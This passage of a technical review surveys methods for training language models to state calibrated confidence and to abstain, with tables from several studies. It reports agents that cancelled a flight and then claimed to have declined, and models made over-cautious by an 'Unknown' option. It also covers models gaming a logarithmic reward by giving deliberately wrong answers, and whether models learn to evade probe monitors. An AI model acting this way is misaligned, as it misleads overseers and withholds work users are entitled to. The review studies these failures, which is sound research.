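The last term is zero only when q equals p, so honest reporting earns the highest average reward, p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. If it has a 60% chance of being right about the composer, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

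The reward for a right answer is essential because the Brier penalty alone can favour wrong answers. On the composer question, an honest model would average −0.24 under the penalty, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, the highest possible score. When Damani's team trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

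The reward for a right answer must also be at least 1 point to rule out deliberate mistakes for every p. If a right answer earned only 0.5 points before the penalty, honest reporting would average p² − 0.5p, which is below zero whenever p is below 50%. A developer who reduces the weight on correctness to emphasise calibration therefore makes deliberate mistakes score better than honest answers again on hard questions.

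### Why a logarithmic penalty can be exploited

The Brier score isn't the only proper score. The logarithmic score also favours honest reporting, with a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Combined with 1 point for a right answer, it gives an honest model an average of

p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 the expected reward is −0.07, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which scores 0. The same is true for any p below about 0.65.

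Under the logarithmic score, a model can raise its average score by making an answer worse if the answer's probability of being right, p, is low enough. A larger reward for right answers lowers that threshold but never removes it. As p rises, an honest model's average score changes at a rate equal to the reward for being right minus a gap. The gap is the penalty the model would receive if right minus the penalty it would receive if wrong. With the Brier score, the gap is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score's gap is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero and so eventually exceeds any fixed reward.

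Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which Qwen 2.5 7B saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. Under the logarithmic reward, the model almost always gave an invalid option with zero confidence, so it had no calibration error but got no answers right. Under the Brier reward, it got 34.4% right with a calibration error of 0.02.

On real questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. It got 59.5% right on the main test, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and was slightly less well calibrated. One reason may be that the toy prompt told the model it could give the invalid option with zero confidence, whereas a model answering ordinary questions would have to discover that exploit.

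### Results inside and outside the training domain

The main experiment trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training examples to give the model a reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

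| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by only about one point. It did less well at separating wrong answers from right ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a model that stated 62% every time. A simple scaffold, which averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens in the model trained only for right answers, ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.36. So on familiar questions, RLCR's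 main contribution was confidence scores that users can interpret directly as probabilities.

On the other sets, RLCR had the best ranking and the lowest calibration error. But an error of 0.21 is still large, since the stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained for right answers to write the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Rewarding abstention wasn't a good substitute for rewarding accurate confidence. A model rewarded with 0.5 points for abstaining had a calibration error of 0.31 when it then had to answer and state its confidence.

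A second experiment used maths problems for training. RLCR again matched ordinary training on accuracy, at 72.7% against 72.9%, and reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier was equally well calibrated on maths and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. Outside maths, RLCR ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.60 against the classifier's 0.55.

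The researchers also tried fine-tuning the maths model first, on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek's R1. This raised RLCR's AUROC on maths to 0.78, but accuracy outside maths fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model would often work out the right answer and then write an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

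### Weighting votes by confidence

Stated confidence can also improve the ten-sample program. The program can add up the confidence stated with each answer instead of counting each answer once. If five replies give 1847 with 30% confidence each and four give 1874 with 50% each, a plain majority vote chooses 1847. The weighted totals are 1.5 and 2.0, so a weighted vote chooses 1874.

Averaged over HotpotQA and the six other datasets, weighted voting was more accurate than plain voting, picking the single most confident reply, or weighting votes by the probability of the text. It again requires the extra computation of repeated sampling, but no second model has to judge the replies.

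The same samples also show whether the model's confidences are consistent with each other. Only one year can be right, so a model shouldn't give 1874 a 70% chance in one reply and 1847 a 60% chance in another, because these add up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's average confidences in its different answers added up to about 1. On less familiar datasets the sum was often above 1, but still closer to 1 than for the model trained only for right answers.

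### When the two goals conflict

In Damani's experiments, RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly, but other researchers found a larger loss. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths problems and tested them on six problem sets, including hard competition problems. RL-ARC is their variant of RLCR.

| Model | Right: ordinary reward | RLCR | RL-ARC | Calibration error: ordinary reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
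|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

This is consistent with the derivation, which describes the best possible behaviour. Training moves towards that behaviour in small steps, and a single step can improve one goal while worsening the other.

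Suppose a model gives the right year in four attempts, stating 90% confidence in the first three and 10% in the fourth. The first three each receive a reward of 0.99 and the fourth receives 0.19, so the average is 0.79. The fourth attempt therefore has an advantage of −0.60. GRPO applies this advantage to every token in that attempt, so the model becomes less likely to repeat reasoning that led to the right year. If all four attempts are wrong with the same confidences, the attempt stating 10% has an advantage of +0.60, and training reinforces its faulty reasoning.

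The shape of the RLCR reward may also matter, because it gives a model less incentive to improve on hard problems. If the model states its confidence accurately, raising its chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to the RLCR reward.

DCPO, which Ma, Wen and colleagues proposed in 2026, separates the two goals by computing separate advantages for the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe it as a response to conflicting gradients, meaning that the two goals push the weights in conflicting directions. In the example with four right answers, DCPO would no longer penalise the reasoning in the fourth attempt for the 10%, and only the number would become less likely.

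Separating the goals of accuracy and calibration doesn't guarantee better confidence, however. Damani's team first trained a model to answer correctly, then applied the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy didn't suffer, at 62.0%, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 when RLCR trained everything together. The team suggests that the first stage may have left the model at a poor starting point, or that the two goals reinforce each other. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with a serious conflict between the goals, so whether they conflict may depend on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

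RL-ARC keeps a single reward but has the model output a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. It penalises any gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The table shows that this recovers much of the lost accuracy.

It also changes which confidence is best to report, because the new penalties favour low numbers. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating about 48%. Since these models tend to be overconfident, lowering every number could reduce calibration error without making the model better at recognising its mistakes. The AUROC results give this some support. RL-ARC raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.83 on maths for Qwen3, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 and from 0.80 to 0.81 for Llama.

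### Making wrong answers disagree

A developer can also train the model so that its samples, rather than its stated confidence, are a better guide to how confident to be. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, CSR, in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They argue that stated confidence is unstable because, in their tests, a Llama model trained with RLCR stated noticeably different confidences when it gave the same answer.

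CSR samples a group of answers to each question and gives every right answer 1 point. It then adds λ times a second score. For a right answer, this is the share of the other samples that agree with it. For a wrong answer, it is the share that disagree. With λ = 1 and 1874 as the correct year, the composer's ten answers earn:

- 1874 (six samples): 1 + 5/9, or 1.56
- 1847 (two samples): 8/9, or 0.89
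- 1871 and 1878 (one sample each): 1.00

Training therefore makes 1874 more common and penalises 1847 more heavily than the two isolated errors. This changes the answers themselves, whereas FUT tries to preserve them while adding hedges. After training, a program samples answers from the model and calculates a confidence score, exp(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy, so ten identical answers score 1.

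| Model | Calibration error before | After CSR | AUROC before | After CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.805 |

These figures are averages over HotpotQA, which was used for training, and three other question sets. The same sampling program produced the confidence scores before and after training, so the gains come from the changed weights. CSR improves those scores, but the user still needs the program to get them, because the model doesn't express its uncertainty in a single reply.

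The reward can also discourage right answers on hard questions. Yu and colleagues increase λ during training until the second score outweighs correctness. Once λ is above 1, a lone right answer among scattered wrong ones gets 1 point while each wrong answer gets more, so training discourages the right answer. This could partly explain why Llama got 27.0% of HotpotQA questions right after CSR, against 30.8% after training for right answers alone. The differences for the other two models were about one percentage point.

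If the model has learned a misprinted date, CSR can help only when the samples vary. Suppose seven of eight samples give the misprint and the eighth gives another wrong year. With λ = 1, each of the seven gets a reward of 1/7 and the eighth gets 1, so training spreads the model's guesses over other years. The samples then agree less, and the program can detect the model's uncertainty. If all eight samples give the misprint, they all get zero and the question provides no training signal.

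### Rewarding confidence that matches the samples

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLMF, a method that aims for faithful confidence rather than accurate confidence. The model states a confidence after each sentence, and the main reward is higher when that number is close to the sentence's sampled confidence.

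RLMF also asks the model to predict how faithful its own numbers are. The algorithm compares this prediction, P, with the actual share of sentences whose confidence is close enough, F, and calculates

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

When a response is more faithful than the group's average, its faithfulness advantage is multiplied by 1 + Z. Suppose three of a response's four confidences are close enough, so F is 0.75. A prediction of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a prediction of 0.25 gives 1.75. Even a poor prediction lowers the multiplier only slightly, so nearly every qualifying response has its advantage almost doubled.

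Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. They also report that RLMF preserves accuracy and that the results carry over to tasks outside the single training dataset. Crediting the gains to the model's self-judgement would require comparing RLMF with a version that simply doubles the advantage.

A second language model then turns the numbers into hedges and edits the text to read naturally. The developer can change the wording for a different audience without further reinforcement learning, but this step is also a scaffold, because the trained weights supply only the numbers.

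As with FUT, the main reward does not lower the model's confidence in a misprint that it repeats in every sample. Liu's team adds smaller goals for accuracy and for calibration against the answer key, and the calibration goal lowers the stated confidence. The result is a compromise between the main reward and the added goals that depends on how they are weighted. RLCR avoids this compromise because its reward depends only on the answer key. If all eight replies give the misprint, one with 70% confidence and the others with 95%, the 70% reply is penalised least and training makes it more likely.

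### Rewards read from inside the model

RLCR and CSR need an answer key, which is expensive for long responses. Checking a biography means looking up dozens of claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replace most of that checking with probes. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and call the method RLFR. They applied it to Gemma 3 12B in four steps:

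1. Gemma answered prompts from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 requests for detailed factual text. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the factual claims and checked them by web search. The team used these labels to train one probe that locates claims and another that estimates whether a claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes the necessary text.
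3. Two further probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.
4. The reward multiplies the probe's score by two ratings from the original Gemma, for legibility and for staying on topic. Reinforcement learning ran for 360 steps.

At run time, the trained model writes 32 versions of each intervention. A program chooses the most common action, then the version with the highest probe score, and inserts it into the response before the model continues. The team estimates that having Gemini score the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, compared with $3,818 for the probes.

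Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims that the model presents as fact) when the trained weights and the probes are used together. The table shows how many remain for every 100 hallucinations by the original model.

| Setup | Hallucinations left |
|---|---|
| Original weights, no probes | 100 |
| Trained weights, no probes | 90 |
| Original weights, probes and inserted corrections | About 69 |
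| Trained weights, probes, corrections kept separate | 69 |
| Trained weights, probes, inserted corrections, best of 32 | 42 |

The weights alone account for 10 of the 58 points. Another 35 come from the effect of inserted corrections on what the model writes next, and 13 from the corrections and retractions themselves. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary, reports that inserting corrections reduced later hallucinations by 24.9% with the original weights. The scaffold without the training therefore removed about three times as many hallucinations as the training without the scaffold. Together they removed more than the sum of their separate effects, probably because training made the corrections better.

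The 10% figure may understate how much this kind of reward could improve the weights, because RLFR rewarded Gemma for repairing claims and never scored its first drafts. The improvement in those drafts was a side effect. They contained about as many factual claims as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so the model hadn't simply become less specific.

### Whether a detector used as a reward remains a good check

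A developer who trains against a detector may no longer be able to rely on it. The model could learn to produce outputs that pass the detector, whether or not they are true. If the detector reads the model's activations, training could also change those activations without changing the behaviour.

Using a frozen copy blocks the second route during training, because the model being trained can change the copy's activations only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues also found little sign of the first route. Gemini graded more interventions as successful as training went on, which wouldn't happen if the model were only learning to fool the probes. The result was similar when the probes selected among versions written by the original model at run time. The success rate kept rising as the number of versions increased, up to 256.

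The reward probes still worked after training. The interventions they selected were equally successful whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, although this test used only one training run. The probes that find false claims also still worked. With the interventions inserted, 85% of their flags were correct and they caught 56% of hallucinations. This second result is only weak evidence about whether training with a probe's reward makes that probe stop working, because these probes never supplied the reward.

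Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the common worry that models will learn to evade a monitor used in training, and cite work by Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) on disguised activations that bypass such monitors. They accept that longer training might change their result, and their evidence, from 360 steps on one model, doesn't rule this out.

A detector can become less informative as the model improves, even if the model doesn't learn to evade it. In an invented example, half of a model's corrections are good, and a probe approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so 82% of the corrections it approves are good. Training then raises the share of good corrections to 70%, but the errors it removes are mostly ones the probe could detect. The probe still approves 90% of the good corrections but now approves 80% of the remaining bad ones, so only 72% of the corrections it approves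 are good.

A developer can detect this by testing the trained model against a source of truth that wasn't used in the reward. Gemini isn't fully independent here, because the probes were trained on its labels and the 58% comes from its grades. The team audited samples by hand, but any mistake Gemini makes consistently would affect both the reward and the result.

### What probes still recover after calibration training

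If training taught a model to state everything its activations reveal about its chance of being right, a probe of those activations would add no information beyond the model's stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 8B whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its forecasts of news events. The score described in its prompt for each forecast equals the RLCR reward minus 1.

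The forecaster's stated confidence ranked its forecasts as well as the best-calibrated probe did, with an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.756, but the probe had about half the calibration error, at 0.044 against 0.093. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Since the ranking was equally good, a table that converts stated confidence into observed success rates might correct this overconfidence as well as a probe does.

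A probe improved more on the stated probabilities of two GLM models without this forecasting training than on the forecaster's. It raised AUROC from 0.669 to 0.768 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.691 to 0.783 for GLM-4.5-Air, and cut calibration error by more than half in both. After the researchers removed responses whose reasoning leaked the answer or the probability, the probe's AUROC advantage was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air. The contrast with the forecaster suggests that training can connect the internal signal to the stated probability, but it isn't a direct test because the models are different.

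A trained model can state much the same confidence without reasoning first. When Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger forecaster from the same family, had to answer immediately, its confidence had a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions with the confidence it stated after reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points. In Podolak and Verma's study, by contrast, R1's confidence was nearly useless without reasoning. The difference may be that forecasting from supplied news articles needs less reasoning than R1's questions did.

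The written reasoning tracked changes in the forecast less reliably. When the team removed one news article from the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's prompt, the stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those, the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. A probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases. Calibration training that rewards only the final number does not reward the model for explaining where that number came from.

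The closest test of calibration training itself used maths problems. Sarfati and colleagues reproduced the DCPO recipe on Qwen3 8B, then trained probes on the original model and the DCPO-trained one. They tested the probes on competition problems outside the probes' training set and compared each probe with the best score that didn't use a probe.

| Model | AUROC: probe | Best other score | Calibration error: probe | Best other score |
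|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After DCPO training | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

Token probabilities gave the best ranking after the probe's in both cases, so the trained model's stated confidence scored no higher than 0.865 at ranking its answers. DCPO training narrowed the probe's advantage from 0.14 to 0.06. But the trained model's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe after a correction fitted to labelled data. The paper gives the difference as 0.040, although the two printed errors differ by only 0.018.

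The training evidently didn't erase the internal signal, but its reward came from an answer key, not a probe. Sarfati and colleagues suggest training a model to state its probe's estimate, but leave open whether this would improve or degrade the signal.

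## What transfers to new questions and what is overfitted

A model trained to decline questions about minor composers will score well on a test of such questions. It may be declining because it is uncertain, or because the question mentions a composer. The table lists four shortcuts that can produce much the same scores as tracking uncertainty, with a test for detecting each.

| What the model may have learned | How it behaves | Test |
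|---|---|---|
| A topic | Declines questions about minor composers, including ones it could answer | Within one topic, compare refusal rates on questions it can and can't answer |
| A question format | States sensible confidence only on questions laid out like the training ones | Ask the same questions in another format, or ask for the confidence in another way |
| A base rate | Declines 40% of questions, or states 60% confidence, whatever the question | Change the share of questions it can answer, and see whether its refusals follow |
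| A stock phrase | Writes "I don't know" where the phrase usually appears, then gives a date anyway | Check the rest of the reply, or what the model did |

Cacioli's control model, trained on shuffled confidence targets, could learn the format and the base rate but still ranked its answers no better than chance, so neither explains the better ranking by the model trained on unshuffled targets. Topic could still explain it, since hard questions may share a topic.

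### Pairs that differ in one detail

Pairing an answerable question with a nearly identical unanswerable one can expose several shortcuts at once. For example, the answer to "A composer born in 1810 published his last song sixty years later and died four years after that. When did he die?" is 1874, but if "four years" becomes "some years", the question has no definite answer. The two versions share a topic, a format and nearly all their words, so a model that relies on any of those will treat them alike and get one wrong. A model that refuses at random with probability r gets both right with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 25%.

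These pairs test whether a model notices that a question can't be answered, but not whether it notices that it lacks a fact, because editing the question doesn't change what the model knows. To test the second, a developer needs matched questions, such as questions about two composers from the same city and decade, where the model reliably gives the date for one and not the other. *R-Tuning*'s claim that refusing is a general skill would be more convincing if it were tested with matched questions like these on unfamiliar topics.

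Edits that make questions unanswerable also need care. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used language models to make competition maths problems unanswerable, for example by replacing the set {1, 2, …, 2015} with "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked 300 edited problems from each model. About 87% of the edits by OpenAI's o3-mini worked, but only 67% of GPT-4o's did. Most of GPT-4o's failed edits left the problem solvable or obviously broken. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a cruder edit for some of its maths and science questions, deleting everything before the final question, so a model could learn to spot the edited questions by their length.

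### Confidence training on new subjects and a new task

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths) and TriviaQA. To test transfer, they held out TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning).

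They made the confidence targets much as *Uncertainty Distillation* did, from how often the model gave an answer, but used only its most common answer to each question. Training on frequencies corrected with an answer key lowered calibration error by 0.27 compared with training on the raw frequencies, but didn't improve AUROC.

The researchers also added a little random noise to the targets. This had almost no effect on calibration or AUROC, but on TriviaQA the trained GPT model used 81 different confidence values instead of 12, which makes it easier to set an exact threshold.

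The table shows GPT-4.1 mini before and after training on all three sets.

| Test questions | In training? | AUROC before | After | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
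| LegalBench | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On average, AUROC rose by 0.17 on the familiar sets and by 0.05 on the new ones, so about 30% of the gain carried over.

The model could have achieved most of the large drop in calibration error on the familiar sets just by learning how often it answers them correctly. Before training, it usually stated a confidence of around 90%, so an error of 0.75 on GSM8K means that it got only about 15% of the answers right, presumably because it answered without written working. Stating 15% on every question would have removed nearly all of the error. But it would also have given an AUROC of 0.5, and the trained model's AUROC was higher, so the model must have learned more than its average accuracy.

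A base rate learned on one set of questions can be wrong for another, which may be why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. RLCR had a similar weakness, with a calibration error of 0.03 on its training domain and 0.21 elsewhere.

Steyvers and colleagues tested a second way of expressing confidence, in which the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons alone didn't improve the confidence that GPT-4.1 mini stated for single questions, and AUROC on the three new sets fell slightly. Training on single questions didn't help with comparisons either. The model became about 2 points worse at picking the question on which its sampled answers agreed more.

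Training GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks raised the AUROC of its stated confidence on the new sets to 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66, each higher than after training on single questions alone. Training Llama on both tasks also improved its stated confidence, but its score on comparisons was 0.66, down from 0.69 after training on comparisons alone.

The researchers conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways to express one signal. Both tasks may instead draw on the same signal, with each kind of training connecting it to only one form of output. Either way, the skill is partly tied to a format. This matters little in practice here, because a developer who wants to compare two questions can ask them separately and compare the numbers. But a model trained to state percentages may not hedge well in an ordinary paragraph.

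### An extra option as a trigger

The format of a question can also trigger abstention by itself. Adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models abstain on many they could answer, and replacing "Unknown" with a random word had almost the same effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* concludes that training may teach models to imitate the surface pattern of abstention.

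The questions came from FLD and FOLIO, two sets of logic problems about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Every question in the table has a definite answer. The last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Questions | Right, without the option | Chose "Unknown" | Right, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | FLD | 78% | 42% | 92% |
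| | FOLIO | 87% | 19% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | FLD | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| | FOLIO | 84% | 22% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 77% | 39% | 88% |
| | FOLIO | 88% | 15% | 94% |

In all six cases, the models were more accurate on the questions they still answered than they had been on the full set, so they were abstaining more often on questions they would have got wrong. They also abstained more often when the proof had more steps, as you would expect if they were really uncertain. The extra option seems to have made the models much too cautious, but they didn't abstain at random.

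Another possible explanation for the random-word result is that both datasets normally include a third label for conclusions that the premises don't settle, so a model could reasonably take any third option to mean that. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty". On four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, where a fifth option has no such conventional meaning, the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time.

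The models' explanations for abstaining are harder to defend. When asked, they said in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was objectively unanswerable. The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Among small Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, although the gap largely closed in the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models. The researchers suggest that declining a training question because it has no answer gives the same training signal as declining one because it is too hard, since both examples end in the same words.

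If they are right, a developer should put the reason for abstaining into the target response, such as "The premises don't settle this" for an unanswerable problem and "I couldn't work this out" for a hard one. The training set should also include questions that offer an "Unknown" option but have a definite answer, so that the option alone doesn't predict abstention. Replacing the option with a nonsense word would be a simple check on the trained model.

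Training can also teach a model to use the words of a refusal without actually abstaining. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images, and counts mixed responses separately from clean abstentions. In one test condition, SFT and a preference method called ORPO raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%, but the share of clean abstentions was lower. With DPO, refusal rates ranged from 31% to 89% depending on the model. A scoring program that only searches for a refusal phrase would not distinguish mixed responses from clean abstentions.

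### Three training stages, one model family

AbstentionBench shows how ordinary post-training affects abstention. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or answers nobody knows. A reply counts as abstention if it declines, asks for clarification, or clearly expresses uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training.

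| Stage | 8B: abstained when it should | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstained when it should | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

DPO increased abstention by 10 points in both model sizes. SFT made little overall difference to the smaller model because abstention improved on most kinds of question but fell sharply on those with missing context, such as a request for a drug dose that leaves out the patient's weight. The researchers suggest that the SFT data contained few examples of that kind, so the model had learned to abstain on particular kinds of question.

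The paper reports that reinforcement learning degraded abstention at both model sizes, but the average loss was only one or two points.

Some of the gains may also reflect overlap between training and test data. Tülu's training data includes part of CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline, and AbstentionBench tests models on other questions from the same set. The scores are also less certain because a Llama 3.1 8B model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt stated whether the tested model should have abstained, which could have biased its judgement.

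Abstention fell much more in models fine-tuned to reason at length. DeepSeek's R1 distilled into Llama 70B abstained on 46% of the questions where it should have, compared with 66% for the Llama model it started from. s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen. Both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so reinforcement learning on the models themselves didn't cause these losses. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, which suggests they had learned to end with an answer whatever came before it.

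### Paired tests of 2026 models

AbstentionBench tested models from 2025 and earlier. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, most of them newer, on tasks that require tools, such as sending email or booking travel. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one element of the instruction, the environment or the tools, and the agent should complete one task and decline or ask about the other. In one example, a user wants a briefing based on an approved 2024 document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

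A model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always refuses scores 0%. A program checks whether the agent took any critical action, and GPT-5.4 judges the agent's final message.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
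| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

If a model ignored the detail that separates the two tasks, its first two percentages would add up to at most 100. The sums range from 135 to 156, so these models respond to the detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost identical sums (155.9 and 155.5), so they seem about equally good at telling the tasks apart, but they differ in how readily they act. Claude would have scored well above Gemini on a benchmark with only unanswerable tasks.

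Across generations, the Claude models gained 13 points and the Gemini models 22 points on the tasks where they should abstain, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining. The companies don't publish a copy of each model after every stage of training, so these results can't show which stage caused these changes.

AgentAbstain also shows why an agent's wording is weak evidence of whether it abstained. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action or delivered the result and then said that it had declined. For example, some agents cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another 17.8%, the agent took no critical action but never said that it was declining. When the problem became visible only during the task, 74% of failures happened after a tool had returned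 the relevant information.

### What later training does to refusals

Companies that adopt a trained model often fine-tune it again for their own work. Shi, Zhao and Song found that four models refused fewer unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The models were prompted to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but they received 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate on the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of maths word problems, fell from 30% to 8%.

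The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax. To remedy it, they replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and give 1 point for refusing to answer those. SelfAware in the table is a set of general knowledge questions.

| Model | Unanswerable maths (UMWP) refused: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable SelfAware refused: ordinary | With 10% | GSM8K right: ordinary | With 10% |
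|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

The three larger models refused about 80% of the unanswerable maths word problems and still got at least 79% of the answerable GSM8K problems right, so they can't simply have become more likely to refuse everything. The smallest model didn't learn to refuse reliably until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

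Shi, Zhao and Song tested the models only on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to refuse anything unlike a complete maths problem would score 100%. They take the results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge and not just a surface pattern, but this test can't distinguish the two. Both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models refused more of these questions than of the unanswerable maths problems they had trained on, which is suspicious because a learned skill usually weakens outside its training domain. An easy way to check would be to test the models on SelfAware's answerable questions, which a model relying on the surface pattern would also refuse.

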